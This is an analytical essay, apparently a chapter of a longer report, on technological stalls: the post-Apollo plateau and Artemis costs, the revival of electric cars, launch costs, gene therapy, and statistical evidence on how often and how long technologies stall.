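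The second President Bush tried again in 2004 with the Constellation programme, which was to land astronauts on the Moon by 2020. In 2009 an expert panel found that the programme's goals would require about $3 billion a year more than it was getting. President Obama cancelled it in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion. Congress kept the Orion capsule and ordered NASA to build the SLS, using Shuttle parts and contractors where it could. Development began in 2011 with a first flight planned for 2016, according to Digital Journal, and the rocket first flew in November 2022.

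The first Trump administration pointed Orion and the SLS back at the Moon and named the programme Artemis. Presidents Biden and Trump kept it, making it the first plan to return to the Moon that has survived a change of party in the White House long enough to fly a crew. Its parts were less secure. In early 2026 NASA stopped work on four of them. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) gives their history, with the inspector general's estimate of when each would have been ready:

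| System | First contract value | Value when stopped | First delivery date | Projected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage for the SLS | $962 million | almost $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Adapter joining that stage to Orion | $131 million | $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Second launch tower | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
| Living module for Gateway, a station in lunar orbit | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025 | July 2031 |

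Together the contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. NASA had ordered the launch tower before settling the design of the upper stage it was meant to serve. The manufacturer found widespread corrosion in the living module. NASA now plans to build a base on the Moon's surface instead of Gateway. *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that NASA has given some of the leftover equipment to Blue Origin, one of its two lunar lander contractors, and uses other pieces to train young engineers.

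### Four billion dollars a launch

NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) estimated that producing and launching SLS and Orion would cost $4.1 billion per flight for the first four flights. According to CBS News, the rocket costs about $2.2 billion, the capsule $1 billion, its European-built service module $300 million, and ground systems $568 million a year. George Scott, then NASA's acting inspector general, later raised the estimate to at least $4.2 billion and noted that this figure excluded $42 billion in development costs. Spread over four flights, those costs would add $10.5 billion to each.

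The estimate includes one year of ground systems costs for each launch, but 3.4 years passed between the first and second launches, so the ground systems alone cost about $1.9 billion for the second flight. This is a good reason for Isaacman to want at least one launch a year.

Apollo's last mission cost about $450 million in 1972, or roughly $3.5 billion at 2025 prices, including a lunar lander, which the SLS estimate leaves out. The two figures do not count exactly the same things, but they give no evidence that the cost of sending people to the Moon has fallen in half a century. By that measure, crewed lunar flight has been on a cost plateau too. A Saturn V could send about 45 tonnes towards the Moon, but the present SLS can send only about 27, which is enough for the capsule but not for a lander as well.

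The inspector general blames the price on contracts that reimburse contractors' costs, a lack of competition, and hardware that NASA uses only once. Cost control typically made up only a quarter of a contractor's performance score, so overruns barely affected its fees. NASA hoped to halve the cost of later rockets by buying launches as a service, a goal that NASA OIG's *NASA’s Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract* (2023) calls "highly unrealistic".

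At a learning rate of 20%, which is typical for aircraft, cost halves after 3.1 doublings of total production, or at 8.6 times the production so far. NASA has launched two SLS rockets, so the seventeenth would cost about half as much as the second. With one launch a year from 2027, it would fly in 2041.

### Artemis II and the date of the next landing

Four astronauts left Florida on 1 April 2026 on Artemis II, flew around the far side of the Moon and splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April. AP's *Artemis II’s record-breaking journey around the moon ends with dramatic splashdown* (2026) reports that they reached 252,756 miles from Earth, about 4,100 miles farther than Apollo 13. It was the first crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit in 53 years and three months.

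Artemis II did not end the plateau. It did not enter lunar orbit, which Apollo 8 had done in 1968, or land, and its distance record beat the old one by less than 2%. The earlier peak was a three-day stay on the lunar surface, which no one has matched since December 1972. Crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit is therefore classed here as a lasting capability plateau that has not ended after 54 years.

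NASA's next Artemis flight will stay in low Earth orbit. The crew of Artemis III is to practise docking there in the summer of 2027 with test versions of two landers, one built by Blue Origin and the other by SpaceX. The landing is to follow on Artemis IV in 2028. NASA has kept two upper stages and both landers as options so that one late contractor cannot stop the flight. SpaceX's lander must refuel in Earth orbit before it can leave for the Moon, which Apollo did not have to do.

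In 2019 NASA moved its target for a crewed Moon landing from 2028 to 2024. Its inspector general wrote in 2021 that NASA would miss 2024 by several years, and the target is now 2028 again. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt this date too. They have some reason to, since the SLS first flew six years late and neither lander has carried a crew. In *'I think we will prevail'* (2026), an interview with Space.com, Isaacman gives the end of 2028 as the date, which leaves no slack in the plan.

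Funding and staffing are also uncertain. Orion accounts for almost 75% of the cumulative cost overruns on NASA's major projects (GAO, 2026). The White House asked Congress to cut NASA's budget by more than 20% in fiscal 2027, and GAO's auditors, quoted by NASA Watch (2026), say the proposed cut adds to doubts about whether NASA can hire the staff it needs.

### Robots and satellites as a substitute

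While astronauts stayed in low orbit, robots went much farther. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, passed the outer planets and have since left the bubble of gas that the Sun blows around itself. The first Mars rover, in 1997, weighed about 11 kg, and the one that landed in 2021 weighs about a tonne. In 2023 a capsule returned 122 grams of the asteroid Bennu to Earth. NASA says it launched the Nancy Grace Roman telescope ahead of schedule, in the same fiscal year as Artemis II. Satellites fared even better because telephone companies, broadcasters, weather services and armies paid for them, and more than 10,000 now work in orbit.

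Robotic exploration also had long gaps. The United States launched no probe to another planet between 1978 and 1989, when much of NASA's money was going to the Shuttle. No spacecraft landed softly on the Moon between 1976 and 2013. The stall in crewed flight seems to have held back lunar science generally, perhaps because Apollo had made the Moon seem already explored.

Robots were better value than crews for most science. The two rovers that reached Mars in 2004 cost about $800 million together, a fifth of the cost of one SLS and Orion launch. A probe also orbited Saturn for 13 years, and nobody could have sent a crew there at any price.

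However, astronauts work far faster once they arrive. One of those rovers took 14 years to drive 45 km, while the Apollo 17 crew drove 36 km in three days. Steven Squyres, the rovers' chief scientist, wrote that a person could do in less than a minute most of what a rover does on a perfect day. Apollo also brought back 382 kg of samples, over 3,000 times as much as the Bennu mission.

Robotic missions let scientists answer most of their questions for much less money, and scientists have often opposed spending on astronauts for this reason. But robots could not replace crewed flight for anyone who wanted people to live on the Moon or Mars. The success of robotic missions also made the stall easier to tolerate, since NASA could keep showing the public new worlds without sending anyone there.

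### Was Apollo an anomaly, or was stopping a mistake?

John Logsdon, a historian of American space policy, argues that Apollo came out of a political moment that has not recurred. The Soviet Union had put the first man in orbit in April 1961, and Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win. In 1962 he told James Webb, NASA's administrator, that he was "not that interested in space". On this view, the anomaly was the spike in NASA's budget. NASA's share of federal spending was 0.9% before Kennedy's decision and 1.0% in 1975, so the end of Apollo returned it to normal. Most polls in the 1960s found that a majority of Americans thought the Moon programme was not worth its cost. Some of NASA's own managers were ready to stop because they expected to lose a crew if the landings went on.

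Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, argued in 2007 that for what the Shuttle cost, the agency could have kept flying Apollo hardware several times a year, including two trips to the Moon. His arithmetic is at least plausible, since two missions a year at Apollo 17's price would have cost about $900 million, or 27% of NASA's spending in 1973. But that price leaves out much of the cost of keeping the factories open, and NASA would have had to give up the Shuttle, which it had sold to Congress as a cheap way to reach orbit. The Shuttle turned out to be expensive, so Griffin's case is stronger in hindsight than it would have been in 1972.

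The anomaly view better explains why the landings ended. Other countries had different politics, and none of them sent people to the Moon either. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972, and the government then gave up. Griffin better explains why the stall lasted so long. US governments could have funded one flight every year or two from the budgets NASA had. Instead they closed the factories, and from 1989 on they kept starting programmes that would take more than a decade and then changing them after five or six years. With the hardware and the people gone, each new programme had to spend heavily before it could fly, which made it easy to cancel.

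Rivalry has returned, since China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and Isaacman calls this "a real space race". But NASA's budget is not rising again, which suggests that rivalry alone did not pay for Apollo. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed the smallest NASA budget since 1961 (Dreier 2025, *NASA's disastrous 2026 budget proposal in seven charts*). Congress refused and gave the agency $24.4 billion, still slightly less than the year before (*Budget of NASA*).

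## Three stalls that ended: electric cars, rocket launch costs and gene therapy

After Apollo, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit also stopped falling. That stall lasted about forty years but has ended, as have the stalls in electric cars and gene therapy. Electric cars recovered because of a battery that another industry had developed, while rocketry and gene therapy recovered mostly through work within their own fields.

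### Electric cars

In 1900, when the US Census Bureau first counted motor vehicles, American factories were building more electric cars than petrol cars. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that 109 manufacturers had built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars (38% of the total) and 936 cars with internal combustion engines. Electric cars were quiet and started at once, whereas a driver had to crank a petrol engine by hand or wait for a steam car to warm up. They could go only a few dozen miles between charges, but this mattered less when motorists were rich. According to *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025), a short history from the engineers' association IEEE, wealthy people typically owned several types of car for different trips.

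By 1914 American factories were building 568,000 cars a year, about 99% of them with combustion engines, according to Gizmodo. At most 5,700 were electric or steam cars, so electric car production may still have been higher than in 1900 even though its share had collapsed. The number of electric cars on American roads peaked at about 34,000 in 1912, and by the mid-1920s hardly anyone was making them.

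IEEE attributes the change to the appeal of touring, the self-starter and Ford's cheap mass production. Petrol cars suited touring better because few places outside the cities had electricity, while any village shop could sell fuel in cans. In 1912 Cadillac introduced an electric self-starter, which replaced the crank. That year a petrol car cost about $650 and an electric roadster about $1,750. In February 1914 the electric car makers' association published a specification for a standard plug so that different makes could share charging stations, but by then electric cars had lost nearly all of the market.

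Early electric car makers lacked a good battery, and so did everyone who tried to revive the electric car over the next eighty years. A lead-acid battery stores only about 30 watt-hours per kilogram. General Motors used one in the EV1, a two-seater it launched in 1996. The battery weighed about half a tonne, held about 17 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and gave the car a range of less than 100 miles. A modern lithium-ion pack of the same weight holds around 80 kWh.

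Governments had tried to end the stall without a better battery. Congress funded electric car research in 1976, after the first oil shock. In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 emission-free. It dropped that target in 1996 after the carmakers argued that batteries were not ready. General Motors leased out about 1,100 EV1 electric cars, then took them back and crushed most of them. Electric milk floats, forklifts and golf carts sold steadily in the meantime, but they did not need a long range, so their makers had little reason to pay for a better battery.

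Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in 1991, at roughly $7,500 per kWh in 2018 prices. A camcorder needs about 10 watt-hours, so its battery cost about $75. A car with a 60 kWh battery would have needed $450,000 worth of cells. Buyers of camcorders, and later of laptops and phones, could therefore pay for the early doublings of production, which car buyers could not have afforded. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 cells of the kind used in laptops.

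The average price of battery packs for vehicles and other large uses then fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year, according to Colin McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at BloombergNEF, an energy research firm. That is a drop from about $88,000 to $6,500 for a 60 kWh pack. The price fell 8% in 2025 even though battery metals became more expensive. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 drop to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a move to cheaper cells that use iron instead of nickel and cobalt.

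Another industry therefore started the recovery, but most of the fall in battery prices since 2010 came after carmakers had become large buyers themselves, helped by subsidies in China and elsewhere. Better batteries might have taken much longer to reach cars if governments had not paid people to buy electric cars while they were still expensive.

Electric cars made up 25% of new cars sold worldwide in 2025, or more than 20 million, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Sales fell in the first quarter of 2026 and then rose 35% in the second, as war in the Middle East unsettled fuel prices. The IEA now expects a share of 29% for the whole year, according to *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). It also expects sales in China to stagnate for the first time this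 decade, though more than 60% of new cars there will be electric.

Whether the plateau has ended in the United States depends on the measure. Only 10% of new American cars were electric in 2025, according to Voronoi (2026), a data site that uses IEA figures, compared with 38% in 1900. But the market is now about 16 million cars, so Americans bought about a thousand times as many electric cars in 2025 as their factories had built in the 1900 count. The number of electric cars on American roads passed its 1912 peak in about 2012. By that measure the stall lasted a century. We treat it as ended because 20 million electric cars are now sold worldwide each year.

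### Rocket launch costs

Launch costs fell quickly at first. In 2018 dollars, Vanguard, one of the first American rockets, cost about $895,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, and the Saturn V cost about $5,200 (Jones 2018, *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*). The average for rockets introduced between 1970 and 2000 was $18,500. Some Soviet and Chinese rockets cost less than $10,000, perhaps because their governments subsidised them.

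Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, find the same stall in a database of 4,405 launches. In 2024 dollars, the average cost per kilogram fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $20,000 in the early 1970s, rose slightly after the Saturn V retired, and stayed roughly level until the early 1990s. The $20,000 figure is about $16,000 in 2018 dollars, close to Jones's average.

The reusable Space Shuttle did not end the stall in launch costs. It needed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants for launch operations alone, and NASA had to pay them no matter how rarely the Shuttle flew.

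Engineers knew how to build cheaper rockets long before anyone built them. Jones cites a 1996 textbook by Wertz and Larson that recommends simpler designs, fewer parts, wider safety margins and higher production. But rocket builders had inherited their designs from missiles, for which performance mattered more than cost. Their main customer in the United States was the government, which needed reliability and put little pressure on prices. NASA also tended to prefer new technology to cheap technology. In the 1990s it chose the riskiest of three proposals for the X-33, a prototype for a Shuttle successor, partly because bidders earned points for novelty. It cancelled the project in 2001, before the prototype flew.

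SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, ended the stall with a conventional rocket. The Falcon 9 burns kerosene and liquid oxygen, as the first stage of the Saturn V did, and has nine identical engines on its lower stage, the booster. SpaceX makes most of the parts itself, and told NASA that work it did in-house for one dollar would cost three to five dollars from a subcontractor. NASA helped by paying a fixed price for cargo flights to the International Space Station instead of reimbursing costs. In 2010 NASA used its cost model to estimate that developing SpaceX's rockets under traditional contracts would have cost $1,383 million, compared with the roughly $443 million SpaceX had spent.

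The following comparison uses Jones's figures in 2018 dollars, with a last row based on a later price:

| Rocket | Cost per launch (millions) | Payload to low Earth orbit (tonnes) | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | $728 | 140 | $5,200 |
| Space Shuttle | $1,697 | 27.5 | $61,700 |
| Falcon 9, 2018 list price | $62 | 22.8 | $2,720 |
| Falcon 9, 2024 list price, booster recovered | $56 | about 17.5 | $3,200 |

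The last row is needed because the widely quoted figure of $2,720 combines the price of one kind of flight with the payload of another. SpaceX's *Capabilities & Services* (2024) gives the maximum payload for a rocket that is thrown away, but SpaceX normally recovers the booster, which carries less because it must save some fuel for landing. The 2024 list price was $69.75 million, or about $56 million in 2018 dollars, since consumer prices had risen about 25%. At that price and with the smaller payload, the Falcon 9 is about 19 times cheaper per kilogram than the Shuttle, 6 times cheaper than the average rocket of 1970–2000, and only 1.6 times cheaper than the Saturn V.

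Jones dates the fall in launch costs to 2010, when the Falcon 9 first flew. That version could carry only about 10 tonnes, so it cost roughly as much per kilogram as the Saturn V. The larger version that flew in December 2015, 42 years after the last Saturn V, was clearly cheaper. By the average that Terzi and Nicoli use, the stall lasted only about 20 years, because customers began moving to cheaper rockets in the 1990s.

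The larger Falcon 9 also made the first successful landing of an orbital rocket's booster, on its first flight in December 2015. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX claims that this gave it a lead of at least ten years over its competitors. The price had fallen before SpaceX first flew a used booster in 2017, so reuse did not end the stall. In 2018, Jones wrote that reuse had not yet cut costs.

Reuse did let SpaceX fly far more often. The Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025 (Geekweek, *Falcon 9 ustanowił nowy rekord. Rakieta SpaceX poleciała 36 razy*, 2026), more than the Shuttle did in its whole career. One booster had flown 37 times by August 2026, and SpaceX recovered a booster for the 680th time on 22 November (The News International, *SpaceX sets 32-hour launchpad turnaround record at Vandenberg with NROL-136 mission*, 2026). The pace has dropped a little in 2026, with 118 flights by the end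 of October. More than 70% of those flights carried satellites for SpaceX's own internet service, Starlink (Wall, *Happy Halloween! SpaceX launches 27 Starlink satellites to orbit from California*, 2026). SpaceX thus created much of the demand its rockets needed, while the Shuttle never had a similar source of demand.

Customers have seen little of the savings from reuse. The Falcon 9's list price rose 19% between 2018 and 2026, to $74 million, although it fell slightly after inflation. New Space Economy, a trade site, attributes the rise in list price while reuse matured partly to SpaceX's stronger market position.

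The cost per kilogram of cargo delivered to the space station fell by a factor of about four from the Shuttle to SpaceX's capsule, if both are full. That is a much smaller fall than the Shuttle comparison in the table suggests, because the capsule itself makes up much of the weight the rocket can lift. Some buyers dispute that launches became cheaper at all. Ravi Margasahayam, a NASA space station engineer, calculated in 2016 that cargo cost about $10,000 a pound on the Shuttle and $27,000 on the capsule. Jones replies that Margasahayam used a third of the Shuttle's true cost per flight and compared a full Shuttle with a partly loaded capsule.

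Launch prices for NASA's scientific missions rose 2.8% a year after inflation between 1996 and 2024, more than doubling over the period, according to an analysis of 88 uncrewed missions described in Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025). The average price was $152,000 per kilogram, because NASA often buys a whole rocket for a light spacecraft and may send it far beyond low orbit. The analysis found no significant change after a new launch provider entered NASA's market in 2016. Cheap launches have therefore mostly benefited customers who can fill a rocket and only need to reach low orbit.

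Terzi and Nicoli's figures suggest that much of the recovery came from customers moving to cheaper rockets, rather than from builders getting better at making the same ones. Since the end of the Cold War, average cost has fallen about 44% for each doubling of the total payload launched, but only about 8% within a single family of rockets. Before 1995, costs within families rose, as they did for French and American reactors. The recovery came from inside rocketry, since SpaceX hired rocket engineers and used their existing technology, but it took a newcomer with manufacturing methods that were already standard in other industries.

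Launches cost an average of $3,868 per kilogram in 2025, and Terzi and Nicoli forecast about $1,600 by 2030. SpaceX already carries about 80% of the world's payload, and the researchers warn in the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* (2026) that a monopoly could keep prices up. The largest further cut would come from Starship, a SpaceX rocket with two stages that are both meant to be reusable. In a November 2026 test it reached orbit, and the launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time after a 22.5-hour flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). The booster malfunctioned and came down in the water, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster malfunction thwarts double catch attempt* (2026), so SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight.

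### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving cells a working copy of a faulty or missing gene. A virus usually delivers the gene, because viruses are good at getting genetic material into cells. Researchers replace the parts that let the virus multiply with the new gene, and the modified virus is called a *vector*.

Doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) treated the first patient in an approved gene therapy trial in September 1990, a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder. She improved, but she was also taking a drug for the disorder, so nobody could tell how much the new gene had helped. A panel that reviewed the field for NIH in 1995 found that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit to patients, and criticised researchers for overselling their results. Researchers had run several hundred trials by the end of the decade. Gene therapy's early peak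 was in funding and expectations, and it produced little effective treatment.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia out of the blood. His case was mild, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused about 38 trillion particles of an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, into the artery that feeds the liver. His immune system reacted severely, and he died four days later.

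The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had enrolled him even though his ammonia level exceeded the trial's limit. They had also not told volunteers that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who led the institute responsible, held shares in a company that stood to profit from the work. When the National Institutes of Health asked other laboratories about adenovirus trials, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had promptly reported only 39. The FDA halted the institute's trials in January 2000.

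A trial in Paris then produced the field's first clear success. Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo treated infants whose immune systems did not work, so any infection could kill them. They took bone marrow cells from each child, added the missing gene with a retrovirus and put the cells back. Most of the children developed working immune systems. But a retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's own DNA, and in some cells it landed beside a gene that can drive cancer and switched that gene on. The first two cases of leukaemia appeared in 2002. Of the 20 children treated in Paris and in a similar London trial, five developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

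In January 2003 the FDA suspended about 30 trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. Investors had already begun to leave the field after Gelsinger's death and the fall in technology shares, and large drug companies then dropped or sold their programmes. Research continued on less money, much of it from hospitals, public agencies and charities such as the French and Italian Telethons.

The field needed vectors that neither provoked the immune system so strongly nor landed in dangerous places. Researchers found two main kinds:

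- **Adeno-associated virus (AAV)** causes no known disease and mostly stays outside the cell's own DNA. Wilson's laboratory discovered several of the most useful varieties in the years after Gelsinger's death.
- **Lentiviral vectors**, which researchers derived from HIV, still insert genes into DNA but are less likely to land beside the switches that turn genes on. Designers also removed the virus's own switch, which had activated the cancer gene in the Paris trial.

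Doctors also chose safer targets. The eye is small and partly sheltered from the immune system, so a treatment for an inherited form of blindness needed only about 150 billion AAV particles per eye, roughly 250 times fewer than Gelsinger received.

China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, though many foreign scientists doubted the evidence. The European Union approved its first in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. The maker charged about €1 million per patient, sold it for only one patient outside trials, and let the approval lapse in 2017. The United States approved its first in August 2017, which adds a gene to a patient's immune cells so that they attack leukaemia, and approved the eye treatment that December. The stall lasted 13 years if it ended with the European approval and 18 if it ended with the American ones.

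Gene therapists and virologists largely solved the problem themselves. They borrowed from HIV research and cancer immunology, but those are neighbouring parts of medicine, and the work did not depend on earlier sales of a consumer product for funding.

By the end of 2025 the FDA had approved more than twenty gene therapies, including one for sickle cell disease that edits the patient's own DNA. Large doses remain dangerous. Elevidys, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, must reach muscles throughout the body, so a boy weighing 50 kg receives about 6,700 trillion AAV particles, about 175 times Gelsinger's dose of adenovirus. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. In July the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta soon resumed them for patients who could still walk, and in November the FDA limited the treatment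 to that group.

Cancer also remains a risk of gene therapy. By 2024, seven of the 67 patients in trials of a lentiviral treatment for a fatal brain disease in boys had developed blood cancers. The treatment's maker, Bluebird Bio, which investors had once valued at about $10 billion, sold itself in 2025 for a tiny fraction of that. Prices of $2 million to $4 million per patient make these treatments hard to sell, and several companies have withdrawn.

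There is no reason yet to call this a new stall. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby whose liver, like Gelsinger's, could not clear ammonia, by correcting a single error in his DNA. They designed the treatment for him alone, in about six months, and delivered it in tiny droplets of fat instead of a virus. He improved enough to go home, though doctors cannot yet say how long the benefit will last.

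### Length is a poor sign of permanence

Two of these three stalls lasted longer than some that are still open:

| Stall | Began | Ended | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars on American roads | 1912 | about 2012 | about 100 |
| Airliner speed, apart from Concorde | 1958 | open | 68 |
| Crewed Moon landings | 1972 | open | 54 |
| Launch cost per kilogram, best American rocket | 1973 | 2015 | 42 |
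| Tokamak triple product | 1995 | open | 31 |
| Nuclear power's share of electricity | 1996 | open | 30 |
| Gene therapy | 1999 | 2012 or 2017 | 13 to 18 |

The electric car is the clearest case. By 1990 it had been in decline for 78 years, longer than airliner speeds have now been flat, and the battery that later revived it went on sale the next year. Launch costs are a weaker example because, by Terzi and Nicoli's average, their stall was shorter than the one in tokamaks. Of the three, only gene therapy recovered on a timescale similar to AI's recoveries from its winters.

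The table cannot show whether a stall's length affects its chance of ending, because its seven stalls were chosen for their outcomes. A stall that has lasted fifty years may well be less likely to end in the next ten than one that has lasted five.

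## How often technologies stall, and for how long

Estimating how often technologies stall requires a wider sample than these seven cases. No one has drawn a random sample of technologies, but researchers have compiled larger sets of performance records, cost histories and investment booms.

### Plateaus in eleven performance records

*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, covers eleven long records of performance. It counts 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21 years.

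| Record | Data cover | Plateaus (first year, length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940, 30 (open) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955, 10 |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933, 5; 1943, 5; 1960, 10 (open) |
| Highest altitude reached by people | 1920–2023 | 1935, 16; 1970, 53 (open) |
| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909, 12; 1939, 24; 1970, 27 |
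| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963, 46 |
| Warmest superconductor | 1910–2020 | 1988, 27 |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935, 5; 1960, 20 |
| Brightest artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943, 17; 1976, 19 |
| Capacity of optical fibre | 1975–2000 | 1985, 5 |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937, 45 |

Six of the 18 plateaus lasted ten years or less, six lasted 12 to 24 years, and six lasted 27 or more. The longest six count as lasting plateaus by the 25-year convention, and four of them ended. Plateaus take up about 45% of the years counted. Some came right after rapid progress. For example, lasers made the brightest artificial light ten orders of magnitude brighter in 16 years, and then the record was not broken for 19 years.

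The average of 21 years is too low, because three plateaus had not ended when their data did. Steam power plants stopped becoming more efficient in 1960 and the series ends in 1970, so this plateau counts as ten years however long it really lasted. A standard correction, which assumes that plateaus end at a constant rate, divides the 376 years spent on all plateaus by the 15 plateaus that ended, giving an average of 25 years. This still leaves out plateaus that began just as the data stopped. The land speed series ends in 1997, when a British jet car set a record that still stood 25 years later. Short series also cannot contain long plateaus. The 25 years of data on optical fibre could not show a plateau as long as the 46 years in which nobody built a taller structure.

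The eleven records are not a random sample either. Three come from a 1981 book, Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, and the other eight from AI Impacts' earlier search for sudden jumps in progress. A jump stands out most after a flat stretch, so a search for jumps tends to turn up plateaus. Records also change only when someone pays to break them, and a technology can improve a lot in other ways while a record stands, as airliners did after their speed stopped rising.

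Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the review, identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical tests. He counts two slowdowns in accelerator energy among the 18 plateaus, though he says its growth never stopped. The review is good evidence that a technology tracked for several decades will probably stall at some point, and that a 25-year stall is not unusual. It doesn't give a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular technology will stall in the next ten years.

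### How well past cost trends predict later ones

Studies of costs cover more technologies and test their forecasts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested six proposed laws for predicting costs by *hindcasting*. For each past year, they fitted each law to the data up to that year, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

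The best forecasts came from Wright's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two laws give similar forecasts because production of nearly every technology in the sample grew exponentially, so each doubling took about the same time. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

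Forecasts became less accurate fairly steadily the further ahead they were made. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the typical error grew by about 2.5 percentage points for each year ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges amount to an expected error of a factor of 2 after 11 years and about 5 after 21.

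Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about three times as large at twenty years. Four fifths of the squared error at twenty years comes from having too little data to know the trend.

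Farmer and Lafond made over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, and the errors grew about as the formula predicts. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that progress was slightly slower than predicted. They also used 33 years of data to forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year. They gave a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which would mean 17 years with no net fall in price.

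These results seem much more reassuring than the AI Impacts review, but the samples favour steady progress. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. They chose which to drop by looking at each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals, and many of those series come from a 1972 book and end just before the 1973 oil shock made the chemical industry's raw materials far more expensive.

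The samples also contain few technologies that people stopped buying. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data. Their forecasts therefore apply mainly to technologies with growing sales, which fission reactors and supersonic airliners no longer had. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 items, a fifth of their original list, and that share is a crude estimate of how often costs fail to fall over a decade or more. The 13 include technologies that stalled, but also commodities such as corn and crude oil, whose prices mostly follow harvests and markets.

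### Busts in share prices

The largest count is of investment booms. William Gildea, who writes about AI investment, studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms in which companies had to build a lot of physical equipment. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that in the busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

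Technical progress can continue through a bust in share prices, as the internet's did with hardly a pause after 2000. The Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, fell by 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. After inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018, almost 18 years later, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. In those years smartphones appeared, and broadband reached most homes in rich countries.

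Gildea's count mixes busts in industries whose products later sold to far more people, such as British bicycle making in the 1890s, with busts in industries that entered a lasting plateau, such as American nuclear power in the 1970s. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample is better suited to finding causes. They studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them, because a list of only bubbles cannot show what causes one. But they also define booms and busts by prices, so their sample cannot give a base rate for technological stalls.

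A bust can still cause a stall in resources if it cuts off the money for building. American railway companies borrowed heavily to lay new lines, and when they could not sell more bonds, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks. EconoFact, a website that explains economic research, describes this as the start of the panic of 1873 and says financial busts and busts in the real economy usually happen together. The railways' own stall was short, since they laid more track in the 1880s than in any earlier decade.

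### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

Forecasters who have no suitable sample sometimes estimate how much longer a trend will last from its age alone. This relies on the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to continue for longer. In one exact version, a trend's median remaining life equals its current age.

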